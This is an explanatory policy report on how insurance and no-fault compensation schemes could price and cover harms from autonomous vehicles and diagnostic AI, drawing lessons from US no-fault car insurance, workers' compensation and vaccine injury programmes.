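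In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Evolving Auto Insurance Market*, a discussion hosted by the investment bank William Blair, Apollo executive Chris Moore explained why older insurance policies are a poor fit for autonomous vehicles. Ordinary car insurance pays for accidents and often excludes intentional acts, and a lawyer could argue that software that steers into something did so intentionally. Product liability insurance has one overall limit for all claims, and its price depends on the maker's revenue, not on how far the cars travel. Car insurers usually charge per vehicle per year, but a robotaxi can work 22 hours a day, while a private car is parked most of the time.

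Moore said Apollo's data support a reduction in collisions of up to 90%. Andrew Robinson, who runs Apollo's parent company, used that figure to suggest that America's $500 billion car insurance market could shrink to $50 billion. That would require expenses and margins to fall as fast as collisions, with no rise in the average claim. Robinson called the results on injury claims very good but declined to share them.

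Waymo has partnered with Allianz Partners on insurance ahead of a planned commercial launch in Munich at the end of 2027 (Browning, 2026, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*). Waymo says the partnership will also support its service in London. It covers fleet insurance, general and product liability, claims handling, vehicle recovery and safety research. The companies may publish joint research once they have operating data. Browning's report gives no price, and Apollo's announcement says only that Uber's partners get "preferred rates", so outsiders cannot tell how much the fall in crashes has lowered premiums.

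A fleet of self-driving cars is in some ways easier to insure than a group of people, because every car runs the same driving software. Moore pointed out that the insurer need not worry about adverse selection, the tendency of riskier customers to buy more insurance. But one fault in the software could affect every car, so the insurer may need more capital in reserve.

### A $56 million verdict

Underwriters worry more about what a jury might award after a bad driverless car crash than about how often the cars will crash. In *Ibott* (2023), Moore warned that insurers could lose more per claim, even if injuries became rarer and milder, because of "nuclear verdicts", the industry's name for very large jury awards. Moore expects lawyers to argue that the company should have tested its cars more before selling rides. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite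 safer roads* (2026) reports that a leading underwriter gave the same warning this October.

A few large jury awards would add a lot to a small fleet's cost per mile. In July 2026 a Massachusetts jury awarded $56 million to a 78-year-old man whose car had been hit by an Amazon delivery driver (Simpson, 2026, *Jury Awards 78-Year Old Victim $56 Million for Crash*). Spread over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, one award of that size would cost about 21 cents a mile, more than three times the six cents that Brad Templeton estimated for insuring human driving. One such award every billion miles would add 5.6 cents a mile, and one every ten billion would add about half a cent.

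Waymo's record can't yet show which of those rates is closer to the truth. Even at one award per billion miles, a fleet would have about a 76% chance of getting through 271.3 million miles without one. An insurer can limit its exposure by capping what the policy pays, but the fleet's owner then bears the rest.

Juries also make huge awards when a human was driving, as in Amazon's case, though they may judge machines more harshly. Clyde & Co's *From Driver to Data* (2026) cites a $329 million verdict in a case against Tesla, where a person was also behind the wheel. Tesla's share was about $243 million because the jury put most of the blame on the driver.

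Underwriters worry partly because victims can collect far more from a company than from an ordinary driver with a small policy and no savings, so the average claim rises even when the injury is identical. Smith described this price disadvantage for automated cars.

Large verdicts could eventually make human driving more expensive too. Moore suggests that a passenger hurt by a human Uber driver might sue the company for not sending an automated car. If courts accepted that argument, insurance for human drivers could become so expensive that a ride-hailing company would use only automated cars. The higher premiums would amount to a human-work surcharge on professional drivers, imposed without legislation.

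### Policies that leave AI out

Some insurers are avoiding AI risks rather than offering discounts for using AI. AgentInsured's online guide, *The 2026 AI Liability Insurance Market Map* (2026), reports that the largest general insurers are filing exclusions for AI risks, while at least twelve specialist insurers and programs now sell cover for them. It also reports that Beazley and QBE limit AI-related payments under their cyber policies to about 10% of the policy's total. These reports are limited, and a cap in a cyber policy is weak evidence of how insurers would cover a missed tumour.

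Excluding AI from a clinic's insurance policy would work like a surcharge on AI, because the clinic would have to buy separate cover or bear the risk itself, even if the software made fewer mistakes than its doctors. New kinds of cover can also cost more at first. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that a Japanese insurer's new policy for AI robots costs about 20% more than conventional industrial cover, though it also pays for replacement workers.

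No malpractice insurer appears to have announced a lower premium for radiologists who use AI, or a higher one for those who don't, perhaps partly because there are so few claims. Suppose an insurer covers 100 radiologists who each face one claim every ten years, and AI cuts claims by 12%, the same as the drop in cancers found between screenings in the Swedish trial. The insurer would see about 8.8 claims a year instead of 10. It would need more than 25 years of data to be fairly sure that the change wasn't due to chance, and by then the software would be obsolete. A national insurer would have more claims to compare and could find out sooner, but it would still have to wait because patients often sue years after a mistake.

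### Who leaves the pool first?

Discounts for AI do not by themselves make human work more expensive to insure. Whether human drivers' premiums rise as others switch to automated driving depends on who switches. Many people expect a rise because they think only the dangerous drivers will be left.

Suppose an insurer charges 100 drivers the same price. Eighty have expected losses of $600 a year each and twenty have expected losses of $2,400, so the average expected loss is $960, before the insurer adds expenses and margin.

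| Who switches to AI | Drivers left | Average expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | $960 |
| 40 low-risk drivers | 60 | $1,200 |
| 32 low-risk and 8 high-risk drivers | 60 | $960 |
| All 20 high-risk drivers | 80 | $600 |

If 40 low-risk drivers leave, the others' premiums rise by 25% although nobody is driving worse. If the high-risk drivers leave first, premiums fall. Either order is plausible, because cautious people might be the most eager to buy a safer car, but robotaxis may appeal most to people who have been drinking or whose premiums are already high.

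Safer cars also reduce the losses of people who still drive. If 70% of losses come from crashes between two cars, such crashes account for $840 of the $1,200 average loss among the 60 remaining drivers. Now that 40 of the 100 cars are automated, suppose those cars avoid 80% of the crashes that human-driven cars in their place would have had. The drivers' average loss then falls by about $269, to $931, which is less than before anyone switched. If the automated cars avoid only half of those crashes, it falls to $1,032. Robinson notes that hitting an automated car costs more than hitting an ordinary one, which would raise losses. Moore adds that the owner of a damaged robotaxi may claim for lost earnings.

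Insurance is also a small part of the cost of automation. Moore imagines carmakers selling self-driving subscriptions for $1,000 to $2,000 a month with insurance included, which would make owners wonder why they should pay extra to drive themselves. But even the average electric car owner pays only about $263 a month for insurance, so saving all of it would not cover the subscription. Premiums are more likely to influence people who already have the software or are choosing between similarly priced cars.

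### What a government could change

A government that wanted premiums to reflect the harm from human driving could start with the minimum cover it requires. PYMNTS reports that 38 American states have rules on liability cover for automated vehicles, with minimums from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. Californians driving their own cars need only $30,000 of cover for each person they injure, even though they are less safe than automated vehicles.

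Suppose a driver has a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of causing a $1 million injury. That risk adds $6 to the insurer's expected annual claims if the policy limit is $30,000, and $200 if the limit is $1 million. Raising the minimum limit would make the driver pay for more of the harm and would also compensate the victim, which a tax would not do by itself. Some drivers would probably drop their insurance, so the rule would need enforcement.

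Lawmakers could also give insurers more freedom to price by risk. Suppose automated driving would reduce anyone's expected losses to $300 a year, and the automated car costs $500 more a year. If the insurer charges every human driver $960, all 100 drivers save $660 on insurance by switching, so they all switch and spend $50,000 to prevent $66,000 of losses. If the insurer charges each driver according to risk, the 80 low-risk drivers would save only $300 by switching, so they keep driving themselves. The 20 high-risk drivers would save $2,100 each, so they switch and spend $10,000 to prevent $42,000 of losses. Fewer people switch, but the net benefit doubles from $16,000 to $32,000. Risk-based premiums would be better at moving the drivers whose switch would prevent the most harm than at getting everyone into automated cars.

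Better access to data would reduce the margin insurers add for uncertainty. Robinson told investors that Apollo was Uber's only insurance partner and that "nobody else gets the data." That helps Apollo, but rival insurers have to charge more for the same risk or stay out of the market. Allianz's *Liability and Safety* calls for a Europe-wide database of every accident that happens while a car is driving itself. The database would also need to include mileage to be useful for pricing. Better access would help injured people too, since Robinson notes that they can't see a car's recordings until the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. Apollo might not have spent a decade collecting data if it had expected to give it away, so a government could require companies to share crash counts and mileage but let insurers keep their pricing models private.

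### Insurers as regulators

Besides setting prices, insurers can inspect a fleet, require safety measures or refuse to cover it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when this reduces harm overall, given that insured people have less reason to be careful (moral hazard). Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

In Trout's model, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. Insurance can do more good when people are already too careless, for example because they have too little money to pay for the harm they might cause. Suppose a company with $1 million in assets has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 million of harm, and a $30,000 precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents $50,000 of expected harm.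 But the company can lose only its $1 million, so the precaution saves it just $5,000 and it doesn't buy it. Full insurance at a fixed price would remove even that incentive. If the insurer instead cut the premium by $50,000 for companies that took the precaution, the company would take it.

Trout thinks insurers can achieve the most with rare catastrophes that harm people other than a firm's customers. For small risks and for accidents involving a firm's own products, market pressure already adds to the effect of liability, so insurers have less to correct. By that reasoning, ordinary car crashes and missed tumours are not the most promising cases. Trout's main proposal is that the government require companies building the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialist insurer they own together. It would not let a company insure itself through its own subsidiary.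 Trout doubts that such an arrangement would arise without a mandate.

The argument is more encouraging about the choice between human and automated driving. Trout notes that insurers can judge how much of the work someone does more easily than how carefully they do it. Lemonade, for example, can count the miles the software drives far more easily than it can judge how closely the owner watches the road. Apollo expects to see data on hard braking and other near misses from about 20 operators on Uber's platform, so it could raise an unsafe operator's premium before anyone gets hurt.

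An insurer may not always want to price risk accurately or prevent harm. Trout cites critics who found that insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Apollo might hesitate to reject an operator that Uber wanted, and Lemonade gains customers from a generous discount. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the policy's limit, because it doesn't pay for that harm.

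## Would no-fault compensation speed adoption or weaken care?

A no-fault scheme pays injured people without a trial. This would spare makers and insurers much of the guesswork about jury awards and might bring safer systems to market sooner. But people who no longer fear a lawsuit may take less care, and some evidence suggests that road deaths rose in American states that adopted no-fault car insurance.

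### Four schemes

New Zealand has gone furthest with no-fault compensation. Since 1974 a public body, now called the Accident Compensation Corporation, has paid for nearly all accidental injuries, whether on the road, at work or at home. The money comes from taxes and from levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners. In exchange, injured people lose the right to sue for compensation, although courts can still award damages to punish outrageous conduct. The scheme also covers injuries from medical treatment, including some late diagnoses.

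American workers' compensation covers only injuries at work. The employer, usually through an insurer, pays for medical care and part of the lost wages, and the worker generally can't sue the employer. *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) describes it as a bargain that labour and management reached over a century ago, and uses it as the model for driverless cars.

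Under no-fault car insurance, injured drivers claim from their own insurer, whoever caused the crash. Massachusetts became the first American state to adopt it in 1971, and 16 states had it by 1975 (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003, *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*). People in these states can still sue, but only if their injuries or losses pass a threshold, so the laws mainly stop lawsuits over minor injuries.

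Under Britain's rule for automated vehicles, the car's insurer pays first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The insurer can pay an injured cyclist less if the cyclist was careless too. If the car had no defect and nobody was careless, the insurer may have nobody to recover from, and owners of automated cars will bear the cost through their premiums.

| Scheme | Who pays | What it covers | Can victims sue? |
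|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's accident scheme | A public fund | Nearly all accidental injuries | Only for damages meant to punish |
| US workers' compensation | The employer or its insurer | Medical care and part of lost wages after injuries at work | Generally not the employer |
| US no-fault car insurance | The injured driver's own insurer | Medical bills and some other money losses | Yes, above a threshold |
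| Britain's automated-vehicle rule | The car's insurer, which may recover from others | Injuries, and damage to other people's property | Yes |

### Did drivers become less careful?

Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, studied fatal accident rates in every American state from 1968 to 1994. They found more deaths under no-fault, even after allowing for the possibility that states with unusual accident rates were more likely to adopt it.

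Cohen and Dehejia compared each state with itself from 1970 to 1998, removing trends common to all states and adjusting for differences such as income, age and crime. They estimated that no-fault raised road deaths by about 6%, near the low end of the range Cummins and colleagues had found. An increase of that size across the whole country would be 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year.

Loughran's (2001) report for the research organisation RAND, *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents*, tested the same idea and found no effect. Earlier studies also disagreed. One from 1982 suggested that no-fault increased deaths, but two other researchers found the opposite when they repeated its analysis with more years of data.

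Cohen and Dehejia think earlier researchers confused the effects of two laws. Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, and compulsory insurance could raise or lower traffic deaths. Newly insured drivers may drive less carefully because they have less to lose from a crash, while those who remain uninsured may drive more carefully because they are now breaking the law. To isolate the effect of no-fault, they compared it with compulsory insurance alone.

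The timing also makes the effect hard to measure. Most of the states switched between 1972 and 1976, when an oil crisis and a new national speed limit were also changing how people drove, probably more in some states than in others. When Cohen and Dehejia look only at the four years around each switch, their estimate is still positive, but it is smaller and could be due to chance. A typical state had about 1,000 road deaths a year, and chance alone can easily move that number by 6% in either direction.

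Another reason to doubt the size of the effect comes from uninsured drivers. Cohen and Dehejia also found that no-fault raised the share of uninsured drivers by about three percentage points, and that each additional point reduced deaths by about 2%. The increase in uninsured drivers should therefore have cut deaths by about 6%. For deaths to rise by 6% anyway, the protection from lawsuits would have had to raise them by about 12%. That seems too much for laws that mainly stopped claims over minor injuries and still let families sue a driver who killed someone. The 2% figure may not apply to the drivers who dropped their insurance under no-fault, but the results are still hard to reconcile. No-fault probably did cause some deaths, though perhaps fewer than these studies suggest.

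Insurance itself may have a similar effect. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, linked higher death rates to increases in the minimum cover that drivers must buy. This complicates the case for making human drivers buy more insurance, because they would have less of their own money at risk. Insurers would have to charge careless drivers more to avoid weakening care.

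### Why no-fault became expensive

Supporters expected no-fault auto insurance to save money by keeping cases out of court. In 1987, injury costs were 12% higher in no-fault states than in states with ordinary lawsuits, but by 2004 they were 73% higher, according to a RAND review that Insurance Journal (2010) reported. The main cause was rapid growth in medical costs. The expected savings on lawsuits also shrank, because the two groups of states grew more alike in how often people sued and how much they received for pain and suffering, according to RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance*.

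Part of the trouble was that car insurers often had to pay medical bills before health insurers did, and they have less practice than health insurers at negotiating prices and questioning unnecessary treatment. In Michigan, medical claims cost car insurers 57% more than claims for similar crashes in other states, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Medical Costs of No-fault Automobile Insurance*. The council also says no-fault pays claims faster, which may help injured people get treatment sooner.

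A fund for automated cars could have the same problem. Suppose an automated car causes injuries that need half as much medical care as those from an ordinary car. If the fund's medical bills ran 57% too high, the automated car would cost 79% as much to cover as an ordinary one, and buyers would see less than half of its real advantage.

### Paying for one's own accidents

Workers' compensation also pays regardless of fault, yet it seems to have made work safer. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi found that it reduced deaths in American workplaces. Deaths are a better measure than injuries, because generous benefits may encourage workers to report injuries they would otherwise ignore.

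The most likely reason for the difference is that an employer's premium depends partly on its own accident record. A factory whose machines keep hurting people pays more, and it can cut its premium by fixing them. Under no-fault car insurance, each person's own insurer pays for their injuries. A careless driver's premium may still rise after a crash, but the cost of other people's injuries falls mostly on other insurers.

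The incentive can be written as a formula. If a company's yearly charge is

*charge* = *w* × *own losses* + (1 − *w*) × *average losses*

then a precaution that prevents *d* dollars of harm saves the company about *w* × *d*. Suppose a taxi fleet could spend $300,000 on better sensors and prevent $1 million of injuries. If *w* is 1, the fleet saves the full $1 million and buys the sensors. If *w* is 0.2, it saves only $200,000 and doesn't buy them, although the sensors are still worth having.

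Petrol levies help pay for road injuries in New Zealand, so someone who drives a petrol car twice as far pays about twice as much in these levies. But the rate per litre doesn't rise with a driver's crash record, so *w* is close to zero for care behind the wheel. Cohen and Dehejia cite research that found more road deaths after no-fault laws in New Zealand, Australia and Quebec.

A small employer's premium mostly follows the average for its industry, because a few accidents are weak evidence of how safe the firm is. The same would be true of a new maker of driverless cars. An insurer or fund could soon base Waymo's premium on its own record, but a company with 50 cars would pay close to the average for years, however safe or dangerous its software was.

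It also matters whether the person who pays can reduce the danger. If driverless cars simply joined the existing no-fault system, owners would pay premiums for crashes they couldn't prevent. Abraham and Rabin explain that those premiums would influence the maker only indirectly. Buyers would have to compare insurance quotes before choosing a car, and the maker would have to work out how many sales it had lost to high premiums and then redesign the car. Making the maker pay for the crashes directly would be much simpler.

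### Making carmakers pay for every injury

Abraham and Rabin propose a federal fund to compensate people for all injuries arising from the use of highly automated vehicles. Manufacturers would finance it, and victims would not have to prove a defect. Passengers, pedestrians and cyclists could all claim. In return, they would give up the right to sue, except for punitive damages or against outsiders such as hackers.

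The fund would pay medical bills without an overall limit. It would also pay up to $1 million for lost wages and up to $500,000 for pain and other lasting effects of serious injuries. A family could receive up to $1 million for a death. Patients would pay small charges, perhaps $25 per doctor's visit, to avoid the runaway medical costs of no-fault insurance. The fund would not cover property damage.

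Abraham and Rabin expect lawsuits over driverless cars to become needlessly expensive. Victims would have to pay experts to argue about whether a better design was possible for software that constantly changes and may be a trade secret. Research they cite from the 1980s found that even in ordinary American car cases, legal fees used up 45 cents of every dollar spent. A later study estimated that a true no-fault system would spend only about seven cents of every dollar on legal fees.

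The fund would give makers a reason to prevent crashes that no court would blame on them. Suppose two cars from different makers collide because one failed to send a warning signal. If the other car's maker had to compensate its own passengers regardless of fault, it would gain by designing a car that could avoid the collision without the signal.

Abraham and Rabin reject law professor Mark Geistfeld's proposal to protect makers from design claims if they warn buyers of the remaining risks and their cars prove at least twice as safe as ordinary ones. They consider the test too easy, since some forecasters expect accidents to fall by 80% to 90%. They also point out that a court can find an MRI machine defective even if it is twice as safe as the X-ray machine it replaced. The same argument counts against Abbott's rule, which requires only that AI be safer than people.

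Their fund has weaknesses too. Each maker would at first contribute according to its market share, and only later according to the injuries its cars caused, so a maker with 20% of the market would start with the weak incentive in the sensor example. The limit on payments for deaths is a more lasting problem. The U.S. Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $13.2 million, so a maker that considered only its payments to the fund would spend too little on preventing deaths.

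### Which plan would speed adoption?

Abraham and Rabin's fund could do little for early adoption, because it would start only when a quarter of all registered vehicles were highly automated. The United States has more than 280 million vehicles, so at least 70 million would have to be highly automated first. Abraham and Rabin chose a late start partly because they thought it unfair to put a new technology under different rules while it caused few accidents. They say the 25% figure is provisional.

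Counting miles would make more sense than counting vehicles. If every automated car were a taxi that drove five times as far as a private car, automated cars would cover more than 60% of the miles when they made up only a quarter of the vehicles. The old rules would then still apply, even though they no longer suited most of the driving.

The fund might even favour human drivers once it began. Suppose a driver turns left across the path of an automated car, and the driver and the automated car's passenger each suffer a $50,000 injury. Under ordinary negligence law, the driver bears their own loss and owes the passenger $50,000. Abraham and Rabin would prefer to abolish the passenger's claim against the driver and have the automated car's maker pay instead. They also consider letting the driver claim on the fund, unless the driver had been extremely careless.

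| Rule | Cost to the human-driven side | Cost to the automated car's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $100,000 | $0 |
| Fund, with the driver allowed to claim | $0 | $100,000 |
| Fund, with the driver insured separately | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Logue's plan, with the two makers splitting the cost | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Abraham and Rabin give a shorter version of their argument in *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Bloomberg Law, 2018), where they say that either way of handling the driver's injury would be better than a lawsuit. But both would make the automated car's buyer pay for crashes that a human driver caused. They suggest a tax credit for those buyers. They also doubt that the cost would discourage makers much, since driverless cars promise large profits and the fund's charges would be easier to predict than jury awards. They may be right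 about the makers, but a buyer choosing between two similar cars would still see the higher price.

Kyle Logue's plan for the Cato Institute would do more to encourage a switch to automated cars, because the price of every new human-driven car would include its crash costs too. Crashes in the United States cause financial losses averaging about 12 cents a mile, so a car driven 100,000 miles over ten years would carry a charge of about $12,000. If an automated car's losses were 82% lower, in line with Waymo's injury crashes, its charge would be about $2,200. Much of the charge would replace insurance premiums that drivers pay now, but buyers could easily see the difference in charges between the cars. Shavell's objection to splitting the cost of two-car crashes would still apply.

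A $12,000 charge in the price of a car would discourage people from buying it, but would do little to make them drive more carefully or less often. Logue expects carmakers to respond by working with insurers, which could charge by the mile and track how hard someone brakes. Carmakers might also lease cars instead of selling them, so they could take a car back from a driver who became uninsurable. Without such arrangements, the plan would have the same weakness as no-fault insurance, because the carmaker would pay for the driver's carelessness.

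Logue doesn't specify how long a maker should be responsible for a car, and the plan's success could depend on this. If responsibility ended after ten years, someone else would have to pay for the crashes of older cars, and people could avoid the charge by keeping a car longer. Logue suggests that higher insurance minimums might help with cars sold before the plan began. Higher minimums could narrow the price gap between old and new cars, but they might also make some drivers less careful.

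### The case for keeping the old rules

Epstein (2020), in *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, would let traffic rules change with technology but keep the rules about who pays after a crash. Those rules survived the move from stagecoaches to railways and then to cars, and Epstein argues that changing them creates uncertainty just when innovators need to know what they would be liable for.

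Epstein thinks courts should usually ask only who broke the rules of the road. If an automated car runs a red light and hits someone who had a green, its side pays, even if the maker tested the software carefully. If both sides broke a rule, they could split the cost. Epstein would have each automated car carry an identifier naming one company with enough money to pay. That company could then seek a contribution from its suppliers.

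Epstein's rule avoids most of the expensive arguments about software that worry Abraham and Rabin. It could also help safer cars spread, because human drivers would pay for the crashes they cause. Waymo, for example, would pay for few of its many rear-end collisions, since its car is usually the one in front. Under the fund, Waymo would pay for its own passengers' injuries in all of them.

But right of way doesn't settle every case. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona who was walking her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The backup driver had reportedly been watching a show on a phone. If the court asked only who had the right of way, the woman's family might lose. Epstein makes an exception when one side knows about the other's mistake and could still prevent the harm. The car's sensors had detected the woman, but the software failed to work out what she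 was. A court would still have to examine the software to decide whether that counts as knowing.

Keeping the old rules would also leave some victims unpaid. About one American driver in eight has no liability insurance, according to figures that Abraham and Rabin cite, so a passenger whose driverless taxi is hit by another car could have a strong claim against a driver who can't pay. Britain's rule wouldn't necessarily help, because it applies only when the automated car caused the accident. Abraham and Rabin's fund would pay the passenger whichever car caused it.

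Epstein doesn't extend strict liability to medical care, because doctors would have to pay for bad outcomes nobody could have prevented, and would charge patients more than many could afford. A fund for diagnostic software would face a similar difficulty, because it would have to separate the harm caused by a late diagnosis from the harm caused by the disease itself.

New Zealand's scheme can pay a patient whose tumour was missed without a lawsuit, but the money comes from workers and taxpayers, not from the hospital that missed it. A hospital that bought better software would therefore save nothing on compensation. To encourage hospitals to buy it, a fund would have to charge each one for its own missed diagnoses, adjusted for how sick its patients were. Without that adjustment, a hospital could lower its bill by turning away the patients whose tumours are hardest to find.

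## What do vaccine compensation programs teach?

Childhood vaccines prevent far more harm than they cause, but they injure a few people who would otherwise have stayed well. Since 1988 the United States has compensated those people through a no-fault program, which is funded by a tax on vaccines and shields the makers from most lawsuits. This program is the closest working model for an AI compensation fund. It has probably helped keep vaccines on the market, but it has not paid injured people as quickly as Congress intended.

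### A vaccine that few companies would sell

In the 1970s and early 1980s, many parents blamed their children's disabilities on the whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine, which doctors gave in a combined shot with diphtheria and tetanus vaccines, known as DTP. DTP's makers faced only nine product liability suits from 1978 to 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three American makers stopped selling it. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

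*Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a review by the health policy organisation KFF, reports that vaccine makers that stayed in the market raised their prices. Families were also unhappy, and the law professor Dorit Reiss notes in CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation* that most of those who sued lost. Some parents were already refusing vaccines, and health officials feared that more would if injured children went without help.

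Congress responded to both problems with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which gave vaccine makers protection from lawsuits and families an easier way to claim compensation.

### From a 75-cent tax to a payment

The money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so a flu shot is taxed 75 cents and a combined shot against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed $2.25. The rate doesn't depend on how many people a vaccine injures.

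An injured person files a petition against the federal health secretary, not the vaccine's maker. Government doctors review the medical records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the secretary. Eight special masters, court officers who work much like judges, decide the cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). The program can pay the petitioner's lawyer even if the claim fails, as long as it had a reasonable basis.

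Fault doesn't matter, but a special master still has to decide whether the vaccine caused the injury. The Vaccine Injury Table makes this easier by listing injuries and how soon after vaccination each should appear. If a child develops a listed brain injury within three days of a whooping-cough vaccine, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For an unlisted injury, the petitioner needs a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing.

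Successful petitioners receive their medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is also $250,000. Congress has not raised either amount since 1986, although prices have roughly tripled. The death payment is less than 2% of the $13.2 million that the Department of Transportation uses as the value of preventing a death.

A petitioner who accepts the program's decision gives up the right to sue the vaccine's maker. A petitioner who rejects it can still sue, but the Act bars most of the claims that might succeed.

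### Hannah Bruesewitz's seizures

Hannah Bruesewitz had a DTP shot in April 1992, when she was about six months old. She began having seizures within a day and had more than 100 over the next month. Her parents petitioned the federal vaccine compensation program in 1995. A special master rejected their claim, though the program paid $126,800 for their lawyers and costs. In 2005 they sued the vaccine's maker, arguing that it should have designed a safer vaccine.

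The Act protects vaccine makers from claims over side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that this bars every claim over a vaccine's design. Justice Scalia reasoned that a different vaccine could always have avoided a side effect, so the word "unavoidable" would have no effect if families could challenge the design. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, would have called a side effect unavoidable only if no feasible design could eliminate it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness, which is close to the ordinary test for a defective car. The majority thought Congress had left improving vaccine designs to federal agencies instead of juries.

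A rule barring design claims would protect AI makers even more than it protects vaccine makers. A family can still sue over a contaminated batch of vaccine. But every copy of a driving program is identical, so almost any mistake it makes comes from its design. Under that rule, a cyclist hit by a driverless car would have very little left to sue over.

### Thirty thousand petitions

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the program, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that people had filed about 30,100 petitions by August 1, 2026. The program had decided 26,670 of them and compensated 13,310, almost exactly half. It had spent about $5.7 billion, including lawyers' fees. HRSA puts the rate at roughly one compensated person per million doses, but its own figures for 2006 to 2024 give nearly two.

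KFF calculates that 77% of petitions decided in the ten years to 2025 won compensation, up from 28% in the ten years before. This may be partly because the government added shoulder injuries from vaccination to the Table in 2017. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

The Act requires special masters to decide petitions within 240 days, but petitions take two to three years on average. More than 3,400 were pending in September 2025, and the special masters were deciding about 1,300 a year, roughly the number being filed. The law still allows only eight special masters, although yearly petitions rose 62% in a decade. A shortage of money doesn't explain the delays, since the fund held $4.66 billion, nearly 15 times what it spent that year.

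Legal costs have also grown, with petitioners' lawyers receiving 31% of the program's payments in fiscal 2025, up from 9% in 2015. Over the same period, the average award fell from about $402,000 to $138,000, probably because more claims involved milder injuries, but each claim still needed legal work. Most injuries in driverless car crashes are minor, so a fund for AI injuries that required a hearing for each one could spend much of its money on lawyers.

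### Who writes the list?

The health secretary can change the list of presumed injuries after outside review and public comment. In January 2021 the department issued a rule removing shoulder injuries, then withdrew it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the current secretary, wants to broaden the list and has suggested including autism, though no credible evidence links vaccines to autism. The program examined that theory in the 2000s and dismissed thousands of claims.

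In January 2026 the health department fired half of the commission that reviews changes to the list. Peter Grossi, who teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates in The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026) that covering only profound autism would cost more than $30 billion a year. Covering even 2% to 5% of those cases, including people diagnosed in the past who could still file claims, would exhaust the fund. In March a group allied with Kennedy asked him to add more than 300 injuries to the existing 47, according to Insurance Journal's *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries* (2026). Public health and law scholars urged him to refuse, saying the evidence was far too weak, according to George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026).

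Other proposals aim to improve the program or bypass it. The Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett's *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2026) describes a July 2026 bill that would let people with pending Covid-19 vaccine claims use the program. It would also raise the number of special masters to ten and the cap to $600,000, according to the Office of Rep. Lloyd Smucker, the bill's other sponsor. Even $600,000 would buy less than $250,000 did in 1986. Another bill would let people sue vaccine makers without filing a petition first, according to Congress.wiki's *End the Vaccine Carveout Act*. In October the health department announced a new research clinic, better monitoring, and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects, according to Alvarado's *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (2026).

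An AI fund's list of injuries could become just as political. A government close to the makers might remove injuries that their software causes, while a government hostile to them might add common illnesses that the software doesn't cause. Before each change takes effect, reviewers should publish the evidence for it and its expected cost.

### Sixty payments for Covid-19 claims

People who believe a Covid-19 vaccine injured them must use the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 2005 for health emergencies. Health department staff decide its cases without a judge. Claimants have one year to file, get no help with legal fees, and usually cannot sue the maker afterwards. They must normally show that the vaccine directly caused a serious injury, because there is no list of injuries that Covid-19 vaccines are presumed to cause. The department now plans to draft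 one, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*.

By June 1, 2026, people had filed 14,152 claims over Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The program had decided 7,407 of them, found 109 eligible, and paid 60. Some people would have fallen ill after vaccination anyway, so the low success rate doesn't prove that the program rejected many real vaccine injuries. But about three-quarters of the denials were for missing records or late filing, so those claimants never learned whether their evidence was good enough.

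The program was also too small for a pandemic. It received 491 claims in its first decade and then more than 13,000 related to Covid-19, according to MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024). An AI fund could also fall behind if a service spread quickly, so its staff should grow with the number of miles driven or scans read.

Britain's Vaccine Damage Payments Act 1979 set up a simpler, taxpayer-funded scheme. It pays a single sum, £120,000 as of 2025, to anyone a vaccine has left at least 60% disabled. Recipients can still sue. The fixed sum avoids arguments about lost wages, but someone judged 59% disabled gets nothing, and someone who needs lifelong care gets no more than any other recipient.

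| | US vaccine program | US countermeasures program | British scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of cause | Presumed for listed injuries | Usually needs strong evidence of a direct cause | More likely than not |
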